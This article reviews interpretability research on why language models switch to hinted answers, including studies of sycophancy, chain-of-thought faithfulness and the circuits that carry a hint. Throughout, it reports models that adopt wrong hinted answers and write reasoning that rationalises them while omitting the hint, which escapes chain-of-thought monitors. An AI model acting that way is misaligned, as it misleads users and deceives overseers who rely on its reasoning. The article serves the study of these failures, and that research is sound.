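# How language models follow hints and biases internally: circuits, reasoning traces and probes

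## Hints, biases and the tools for tracing their effect

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often switch from a correct answer to another one when something in the prompt suggests it, such as a user's opinion, an expert's opinion or a stray formatting tag. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), sometimes contains a long defense of the new answer but no mention of what changed it. Researchers first studied the effect by comparing answers and reading the reasoning. More recently, they have examined the models' internal components to find which ones carry the suggestion and how it affects the answer. Models also have biases that don't come from an explicit hint, such as a preference for the option in a certain position, and researchers can study these with much the same tools.

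### One question, asked twice

Chua and Evans (2025) give a typical case in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* When asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answers Mississippian. If a sentence before the question says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model can switch to B, Hohokam. The reasoning that leads to B comes in two versions. One identifies Mississippian as the best fit, notes that the professor chose a different answer, and defers to the professor. The other associates the Hohokam with temple mounds, maize and squash, and concludes B without mentioning the professor.

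The question alone is the plain prompt, and the question with the professor's view is the hinted prompt. A hint is any cue in the prompt that points to one answer, right or wrong. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compares the model's answers to the two prompts and sorts the results into three outcomes. In a motivated case, the model gives the hinted answer $h$ to the hinted prompt but not to the plain one. In an aligned case, it answers $h$ to both. In a resistant case, it gives the same answer, other than $h$, to both. The scheme leaves out a few cases in which the hint moves the model from its plain answer to a third option.

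Motivated reasoning here means written reasoning that justifies an answer the model adopted because of the hint. The term describes behaviour and makes no claim about desires. In the hinted run, motivated and aligned cases both end in $h$ and their reasoning can read much the same, so telling them apart requires the plain run, which nobody has in ordinary use.

Models also sometimes change their answers because of randomness or sensitivity to wording. Chua and Evans estimate that this happens around 1% to 5% of the time, whereas their hints made reasoning models switch around 10% to 30% of the time. A few of the cases counted as motivated are therefore accidental. *CRoS* (2026) is designed to reduce this problem. It keeps only questions that the model first answers correctly, uses only wrong hints, and replaces multiple choice with open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess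 a particular wrong answer by chance.

Studies use many kinds of hint. Most of those below come from Chua and Evans, Mirtaheri and Belkin, or Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests twelve reasoning models. The last comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests closed-source models on medical reasoning and gives each hint in a correct and a wrong version.

| Kind of hint | What the hinted prompt contains | Source |
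|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | "I think the answer is (X)" | Chua and Evans, on earlier work |
| Expert's view | "An expert indicates the answer is A" | Mirtaheri and Belkin |
| Prefilled answer | An assistant reply, already in place, that gives A; the user then asks for the reasoning | Mirtaheri and Belkin |
| Claimed earlier answer | A sentence telling the model that it chose this option in a previous conversation | Young |
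| Metadata | An XML tag for the correct choice, with the letter inside | Mirtaheri and Belkin |
| Grading rule | A note that the automatic grader expects a certain letter | Young |
| Stolen answer key | A note that unauthorised access to the key revealed the letter | Young |
| Marked examples | Easy sample questions with a black square by each right answer, then a square by one option of the real question | Chua and Evans |
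| Mislabelled example | The same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | Chua and Evans |
| Option order | The options rearranged so that the target is always (A) | Young |
| Argument | A long case for one option | Chua and Evans |
| Pushback | "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Chua and Evans |
| Bare statement | "Hint: The correct answer is option B." | *Faithful or Just Plausible?* |

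Pushback fits the definition loosely, since it points away from one answer without naming another. The user's opinion is the classic case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Chua and Evans switched to a professor's opinion because their models had become less responsive to users' opinions.

Small differences in a hint's form seem to matter a great deal. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three hints on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The prefilled answer was the strongest hint and the metadata tag the weakest. Young ranked hints by how often they shift the answer, and the claimed earlier answer came near the bottom, below metadata. Both papers call their earlier-answer hint "consistency", but Mirtaheri and Belkin put the answer into the conversation as the model's own turn, while Young only tells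 the model that such a turn took place. This may explain part of the gap, though the models differ too. The questions also matter. Mirtaheri and Belkin got the most resistant cases on algebra problems and many more motivated ones on commonsense questions, where there is less to check an answer against.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The paired design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the 2023 tests, in which the researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that place, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order.

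Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, with and without one of six kinds of hint. Where a model had used the hinted answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether the chain of thought referred to the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's referred to it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The article cautions that a model given the hint doesn't need to reason, because it can repeat the hint. The result may not carry over to tasks that a model can only do by writing out its steps.

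Those two percentages became the standard figures. They matter because one safety proposal relies on a CoT monitor, a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought and judges whether something is wrong. The monitor cannot detect what the chain of thought omits. However, the figures are less reliable than their frequent citation suggests.

Chua and Evans counted a mention only if the reasoning described the hint's effect on the answer. With the professor hint, DeepSeek-R1 did this in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. With pushback, every model's rate was near zero. Young used more explicit wordings of the six hints and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across the twelve models.

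Some of this spread comes from the judge. Young scored the same 10,276 switched cases in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, while a keyword filter backed by a panel of three other models found one in 82.6%. For the expert hint alone, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%, respectively. A model can mention a professor in passing in its chain of thought but reach its answer on other grounds, and judges differ on whether that counts as an acknowledgement. The rate also depends on which text is scored. In a rougher keyword count, Young found hint words in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers shown to users.

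Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that an explanation that omits a cause may be incomplete without being false, since any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose explanations omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases where the model switched its answer. They then sampled many answers to each question instead of one. Under the professor hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples mentioned the hint came close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was given through metadata tags or black squares, extra samples made little difference. One mention in sixteen samples is not much use to a reader who has one transcript, but the objection still holds insofar as a transcript that omits the hint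 does not settle what the reasoning did.

A re-test in 2026 gave the six hints to thirty models, as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and every one still followed wrong hints some of the time. The test therefore remained useful, although Anthropic had stated in its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) from Claude Opus 4 onward that its models now used such hints too little for the test to reveal much. The newer Claude models did follow wrong hints less than those of early 2025. A user's opinion had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 any more, but leaked grading code influenced it far more than any other hint. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most easily swayed and seldom mentioned the hint.

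The re-test also found that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap is an artefact, because a correct hint only counts on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. With those questions removed, the gap was still 19 points. On DeepSeek-R1, a modern judge again gave an acknowledgement rate far above 39%, while an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave one close to 39%.

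In the re-test, the recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models show only a summary of their reasoning. The full reasoning may have mentioned a hint that the summary omits, and outsiders cannot check. Studying a model's internals requires its parameters, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models. This is why such studies so often use small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

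### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of this process that most later work uses. In this description, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

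Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), and they act in turn. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, and leaving out a normalisation step,

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}),$$

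where $x^{l}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token, which in a multiple-choice test may be the letter A or B.

The attention part consists of many attention heads that work side by side, and their job is to move information between positions. For a head at position $i$ the output is

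$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head reads from each earlier position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it copies from there and in what form it writes that information. Elhage and colleagues stress that one set of parameters determines where a head attends and a separate set determines what it copies. A hint could therefore work through a head either by shifting its attention to a different option or by changing the content it copies from the same positions.

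MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately and do not move information between positions. Researchers often think of them as a store of learned facts, each retrieved when a matching pattern appears in the residual stream. Because a hint comes early in the prompt and the model produces its answer at the last position, some attention heads must carry the hint's effect forward, in one step or several. When the model writes a chain of thought, the hint can also affect the answer by shaping the reasoning, since later positions can attend to each token the model writes.

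### Reading activations

The values inside a network during a run are its activations. Two common tools read them and leave the run untouched.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to see how the model refines its prediction from layer to layer, and warns that the readings may be noisy in early layers. With paired prompts, one can follow the scores of the competing options through both runs. Suppose Mississippian scores highest up to layer 20 of the hinted run and Hohokam from there on, while Mississippian stays ahead throughout the plain run. One would then look for the switch around layer 20. However, the lens only shows information that is already in the form the output uses, so an answer it doesn't show may still be present in another form.

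A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a case is motivated or aligned. The simplest probe is one matrix that turns a residual-stream vector into a score for each label. The language model stays fixed. Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues repeat the standard warning that high accuracy shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe for motivated cases might score well by detecting signs that the model finds a question hard, because hints work better on hard questions, and this would reveal little about how the hint affects the model's answer.

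Both tools thus give correlations. Showing that a component causes the switch requires changing that component and observing the effect on the answer.

### Changing activations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the method with factual prompts in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the output moves from Rome toward Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every layer, position or head of interest. Because the two prompts share their grammar and topic, the patch isolates the effect of changing the landmark.

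For hints, the two runs are the plain and the hinted one, and the measure is usually a logit difference, here the logit of the correct answer minus that of the hinted answer. It needs a scale if results from different questions are to be comparable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a common normalisation, which in the terms of paired prompts becomes

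$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{hinted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{plain}} - \text{LD}_{\text{hinted}}} .$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the full preference of the plain run.

The question about the mound builders can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. In the plain run, the logit of Mississippian exceeds that of Hohokam by 3, which makes it about 20 times as probable. In the hinted run the difference is −2, so Hohokam is about 7 times as probable. The researcher then repeats the hinted run but replaces the output of a single attention head at the last position with the same head's output from the plain run, and the difference rises to 1. Recovery is (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6, so this one head out of hundreds accounts for a large part of the hint's effect. Mississippian, the right answer,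 is again more probable than Hohokam, though by less than in the plain run.

If the researcher had recorded only whether the answer flipped, this patch would have seemed to remove the hint's effect completely. Another patch that raised the difference from −2 to −0.5, a recovery of 0.3, would have seemed to do nothing. This is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to accuracy. However, the logit difference can rise either because the correct answer's logit rises or because the hinted answer's logit falls. A patch that disrupted the model's computation and left both options with equal logits would give a difference of 0, which in this example is a recovery of 0.4, without restoring any knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

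The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from the plain run into the hinted one shows which are sufficient to restore the plain answer, while copying in the other direction shows which ones the plain answer needs in their original state. The two tests often give different results. Suppose two heads both carry the hint to the last position, and either is enough to flip the answer. Replacing one head's activation in the hinted run with its activation from the plain run changes nothing, because the other head still delivers the hint. The first head therefore looks irrelevant, even though copying its hinted activation into the plain run would flip the answer.

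Patching the residual stream at the last position late in the network can also recover much of the effect for a trivial reason. The stream there already holds the result of all the earlier computation, so copying it copies the answer. Researchers learn more from the depth at which recovery starts to rise, and then from which heads or MLP layers near that depth cause the rise. Each patch requires a separate run of the model, so they tend to start with whole layers and then move on to single heads.

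Ablation is cruder than patching. It removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and leaves the rest of the model in place. If the model stops following the hint, the component was necessary in some way. But ablation removes all of a head's functions, including those unrelated to the hint, whereas a patch swaps only what differs between the two prompts. Compensation by other heads can also be enough to make an important head look unimportant under ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when another head fails, and cite one measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

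Steering adds a vector to the residual stream during a run to push behaviour one way. The vector is often the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, such as prompts where the model followed a hint minus prompts where it didn't. If adding the vector makes the model follow hints more often and subtracting it makes the model follow them less often, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour. This is weaker evidence about ordinary runs than a good patch gives, because a large enough vector can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce.

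Researchers use interventions like these to assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They can also use attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features influence one another for a single prompt. They usually don't show that a circuit is the smallest one that would produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a patching result applies only to the prompts used to obtain it. If only the hinted prompt mentions a professor, patching may pick up heads that respond to any mention of an expert, along with those that carry the letter B. Comparing "the professor thinks A" with "the professor thinks B" isolates the effect of the letter. Neither comparison tests whether the same heads would carry a hint from a metadata tag.

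## Whether the correct answer is overridden or erased

Activation patching can show which components switch the model's answer from Mississippian to Hohokam, but not what happens to the correct answer, Mississippian, inside the model. Papers on hints describe the correct answer as overridden, suppressed or erased, and these words imply different things about the model. There are four main possibilities.

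| Account | What happens in the hinted run | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Never formed | The hint steers the computation before the model has worked out the correct answer | No layer favours the correct answer, and no probe can read it |
| Overridden | The model works out the correct answer, and later layers put another in its place | The correct answer leads in middle layers and then falls behind; removing some late components brings it back |
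| Erased | The model works out the correct answer, and the hint then destroys the information | Probes can read the correct answer in earlier layers but not in later ones, even probes trained on hinted runs |
| Registered | The activations carry a signal that the suggestion is wrong, and the model agrees anyway | Right and wrong suggestions produce different activations even when the model agrees with both |

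The registered account is compatible with any of the others because it concerns the suggestion, not the right answer. A model might carry a signal that Hohokam is wrong without having retrieved Mississippian. The other accounts conflict with one another, but no single tool can distinguish them. Even if the correct answer never appears in the logit lens, the model may still represent it in a form the lens cannot read. Most studies also look only at the last token position, so they could miss a correct answer that survives at another position.

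### Wrong examples and late layers

The clearest early evidence of an override comes from prompts that contain wrong examples rather than an opinion. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models a series of labelled texts followed by a new text to label. The tasks came from fourteen datasets and included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. In one version all the labels were correct, and in another they were consistently wrong, with every positive sentence labelled "negative", for example. With 40 wrong examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the examples suggested about twice as often as it did without examples, so the wrong examples did not simply confuse it.

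Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer. In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. It diverged sharply at what they called the critical layer, which for GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. When GPT-J was given wrong examples, skipping everything after layer 16 raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 worked almost equally well (47.6%), while removing only the MLPs made little difference (38.0%).

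This pointed to late attention heads that copy from the examples. Halawi and colleagues called them false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying whatever followed the current token last time. A false induction head attends to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new item and makes those labels more probable. In a toy dataset where vegetables are labeled "sport", such a head copies "sport" from the entries for tomato, garlic and kale when the model classifies a beet. Halawi and colleagues picked the five GPT-J heads that showed this pattern most strongly on the toy data and set their outputs to zero. Across fourteen real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correctly labeled examples and its accuracy with incorrectly labeled ones, and it barely lowered accuracy with correct labels.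 Zeroing five random heads hardly reduced the gap.

A control experiment suggests that the model does abandon a correct answer, rather than learning a new code in which "negative" means positive. When the researchers replaced the two sentiment labels with A and B, accuracy in the early layers was no better than chance, so in the main experiment those layers must have relied on the words' real meanings. However, the override explains only part of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples. The gap had already reached 16 points by layer 16, and most of the full gap remained after the five heads were removed.

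Later work found similar late changes in other settings. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-9B example sums that were all too high by one, such as 1+1=3, and the model usually continued the pattern. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums, the model went from 86% accuracy on the altered sums to 100% on ordinary addition. They infer that early layers compute the usual sum and late heads then add one, and they suggest that sycophancy may have a similar structure. *CoRect* (2026) examined 500 questions for which a passage in the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned. In 128 of them, the correct answer led until the last layer. A user's bare opinion may not work the same way, because it neither teaches the model a rule, as a set of examples does, nor supplies apparent evidence, as a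 passage does.

### A wrong opinion from the user

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU questions. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models agreed with the user on 63.7% of questions on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%, whereas random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The agreement rate includes questions that a model would have missed anyway, so it doesn't measure how often the models switched from a correct answer.

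To find where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and calculated a decision score for each option $x$ at each layer:

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{lowest}}}{l_{\text{highest}} - l_{\text{lowest}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $l_x$ is the option's logit at that layer, $l_{\text{lowest}}$ and $l_{\text{highest}}$ are the lowest and highest logits among the four options, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The leading option always scores 1 and the last one 0. Logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give scores of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, but so do logits of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, where the model barely prefers any option. The score therefore shows how the options compare within a layer but not how strong the preference is.

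In Llama, the scores were much the same with and without the user's opinion up to about layer 10. They separated between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated in the hinted run. In the plain run, the correct answer pulled ahead over the same layers. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like a correct answer that never formed than one that was overridden. Halawi and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall, whereas here the correct answer never gained a strong lead in the hinted run, as Wang and colleagues point out.

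Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B under stricter conditions. They kept only science questions that the model answered correctly without a user's opinion and wrongly with one, so ignorance cannot explain why the correct answer did not rise when the opinion was present. All four options stayed near 25% until layer 16. After that, the correct answer rose in the run without the opinion, and the user's answer rose in the run with it. The model therefore seems to settle on a letter only once at the last position, after the opinion has already influenced the choice. The logit lens could still have missed an earlier trace of the correct answer. It also missed the opinion, which Chen and colleagues detected at the last position several layers earlier by patching.

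Wang and colleagues also propose a second stage, in which a deeper change of representation follows the shift in preference near layer 19. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ, between the logit-lens predictions of the plain and hinted runs. It stayed close to zero for most of the network and rose steeply in the last layers. The paper gives its peak in Llama as layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another, and layer 23 is probably where the steep rise begins. But the measure of preference and the KL divergence come from the same readings, and only the KL divergence depends on how confident the prediction is, so a single shift that starts as a narrow lead and then grows would produce the same delay.

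The patching experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It patched the layer where the plain and hinted runs diverge most, which in Llama is layer 32, the last one. Copying the plain activation into the hinted run reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and copying the hinted activation into the plain run made the model choose the user's answer 47% of the time. A patch that late mostly copies the finished answer, so it cannot show where the opinion took effect or whether a correct answer existed earlier.

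### What a probe accuracy of 0.05 means

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) make the strongest claim in this literature, arguing in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* that a hint can erase the correct answer. They took questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a hint with a wrong answer after the options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Other versions attributed the same wrong answer to a chief medical resident, a third-year medical student or a first-year student. The physician's hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Hints from lower-ranked people had less effect. In Gemma, the resident's hint flipped 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68.

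Using the logit lens, Joswin and colleagues found that the physician's letter overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen, and stayed ahead from there on. They then trained probes to read the correct letter from the residual stream in runs without the hint and applied them to hinted runs. On questions where the physician's hint had flipped Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28. On questions where Gemma had resisted the hint, the probes remained almost perfectly accurate. Nonlinear probes, which can detect more complicated patterns, failed in the same way as linear ones. The researchers take this as proof that the model has lost the information and not merely rearranged it.

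If the activations contained nothing about the answer, the probe would guess among four letters and be right about 25% of the time. Its accuracy of 0.05 is far below that, so it must be using some information, evidently the hinted letter. Late in a plain run, the last position holds the letter that the model is about to output. When the model answers correctly, this is also the correct letter, so training does little to make the probe distinguish the two. In a flipped run, the model is about to output B and the probe reads B, which counts as an error because the researchers selected questions on which B is wrong. The low accuracy therefore shows little more than that the model switched its answer.

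Joswin and colleagues accept part of this, since they write that the hinted answer occupies the space where the probe looks for the correct one. That is a replacement in one code at one position. If the starting level of 0.9 applies to the hinted runs themselves, it suggests that Gemma had formed the correct answer at the last position before the hinted one displaced it. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used persuasive passages instead of expert hints and likewise found a jump from one option's code to another's, with no general loss of knowledge.

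*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also reports a reversed probe. In one of its datasets, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements go against the user's expectation and count as lies. A probe trained on those labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Since chance is 0.5, the probe had picked up some information about truth, but with the sign reversed.

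*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal test of whether a model recognises a fact. When a model had learned to hide its knowledge, the test still detected recognition of 85% of the concealed items, compared with 30% of items the model did not know. When the researchers instead used a training method designed to remove knowledge from Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown items. Actual forgetting therefore lowered the score only to about the level of ignorance, whereas the letter probe fell far below that level.

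A fairer test for erasure would train a new probe on hinted runs and check whether it recovers the correct letter. The nonlinear probes of Joswin and colleagues don't do this, because they too were trained only on plain runs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test for a different kind of error. On trials where a model had output the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe trained on those trials found the right value in the final layer 73.9% of the time. The correct answer can therefore remain in the residual stream through the final layer even when the model outputs a wrong one, though nobody has shown that this happens with an expert's hint.

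The order of the prompt sets a firmer limit on what a hint can erase. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question and the options. Since no position can read from later ones, the activations at all the question and option tokens are the same in the plain and hinted runs. The hint therefore can't change any information those positions hold about the correct answer, only what later positions take from them. This limit doesn't apply in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the opinion comes first and can influence how the model processes every word of the question.

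In one example, a model's written reasoning also counts against erasure. Joswin and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step about a man with untreated diabetes, and told it that a physician favoured option C. Gemma still worked out that his urine should show a low pH, low bicarbonate and high ammonium, but then chose C, which lists raised bicarbonate. Other cases look more like erasure. Without a hint, Qwen correctly linked a newborn's caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease. With a hint, it attributed the smell to a different disease that fitted the physician's answer. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that outcomes vary but not how common each one is.

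### Adding the hint as a vector

Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the hint's effect directly. For each question $q$ they calculated the difference between the last position's activations with the physician's hint and without any hint, at the layer where the hinted letter takes over. Adding this vector to the plain run flipped 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. The calculation is simple:

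$$h_q^{\text{plain}} + \left(h_q^{\text{physician}} - h_q^{\text{plain}}\right) = h_q^{\text{physician}} .$$

The experiment is therefore an ordinary activation patch. It shows that by this layer the last position already holds most of the information needed to produce the hinted answer.

The average of these vectors over all questions flipped at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint's influence depends on the content of each question and that no general "trust more" direction exists, which would rule out simple steering as a remedy. A narrower explanation is that the hinted letter has to vary between questions, because no letter is wrong for all of them, and averaging over different letters largely cancels out their effects. A separate average for each hinted letter would show whether the vector depends on the question or only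 on the letter.

A second version used vectors for the difference between the physician's hint and the first-year student's. Both hints name the same letter, so the difference should isolate authority. Adding each question's own vector to its run with the resident's hint lowered accuracy toward the level seen with the physician's hint, but adding the average vector again did almost nothing. Here too, the physician's hint probably adds a stronger push toward the particular letter it names, which averaging across questions would remove.

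### Why expertise matters in one study and not in the other

The effect of rank in these medical questions contradicts a main conclusion of Wang and colleagues, that users' claims of expertise make almost no difference. In their experiment, users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before giving their opinion. Wang and colleagues report that this changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model, although their detailed results show a spread of 7 points for Pythia. The results look different in another version of the experiment, where the user reports the opinion of a third person with the same level of expertise.

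| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65% | 64% | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51% | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| Falcon-7B | 91% | 88% | 77% | 71% |

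The percentages are the share of questions on which the model agreed with the wrong opinion. Every model agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6 points on average. In the third person, however, expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points in all four instruction-trained models, but not consistently in the other three.

This also undermines Wang and colleagues' explanation of their result, that the models do not represent expertise at all, because a model whose answers depend on the level of expertise must represent it somewhere. They base the explanation on a plot of Llama's activations in which the three levels of expertise overlap. But the plot keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, and expertise may be represented in others.

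Part of the disagreement therefore comes from who holds the authority. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models may discount a speaker's own claim to be an expert more than a report about somebody else, because anyone can make such a claim. They also note that their ranks are recognised positions in a hierarchy, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly describe levels of skill, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. The doctors and students in Joswin and colleagues' study comment only on medicine. They say the speakers in the other study have randomly assigned fields, so a novice in statistics may comment on quantum computing. Wang and colleagues write only that each introduction names "the MMLU subject", which may mean the subject of the question itself. The hint also comes after the question in one study and before it in the other.

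The choice of model cannot be the main reason, because both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and got different results. Nobody has changed the remaining factors one at a time. The third-person results suggest that the speaker matters, but the 11-point increase in Llama is far smaller than the difference between a physician and a first-year student on the medical questions. Credentials, topic and order probably account for much of the rest.

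### A signal that the user is wrong

A model that gives the hinted answer may still carry a signal that the hint is wrong, and there is some behavioural reason to suspect this. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models that could correct a false claim when it was presented on its own. When the same claim was part of a routine task, they failed to correct it in 19% to 90% of cases. One model that corrected 99% of the isolated claims failed to correct 31% when they were part of a task.

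Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for such a signal in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main prompt states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The stated answer is right in half of the prompts and wrong in the other half. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output depends on this difference:

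$$w = \left\lVert W_O\left(\bar{v}^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}^{\,\text{right}}\right)\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the values that the head has gathered by the last position and $W_O$ is its output matrix. A second ranking came from prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false, with no user opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 highest-ranked heads were the same in both rankings, when chance would give about one. Across the twelve models the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

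Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So in the intact model, these heads help it disagree. Chen and colleagues found early heads with the opposite effect. These heads carry the user's opinion, and removing them makes the model agree less.

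The effect of silencing varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at 50%, which is chance level, so it doesn't show that any knowledge survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads performed the same function. A broader intervention removed the residual-stream direction that separates wrong from right opinions. It raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

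Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's method looks for the wrong heads. It compares two prompts that both contain a user's opinion, true in one and false in the other. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the model does with any opinion and leaves the heads that distinguish true claims from false ones. Those heads would be expected to do the same for statements without a user. The objection is sound if the aim is to explain how an opinion gets into the answer. It is weaker against the claim that the model registers an error, because the evidence for that claim has to come from heads that track truth.

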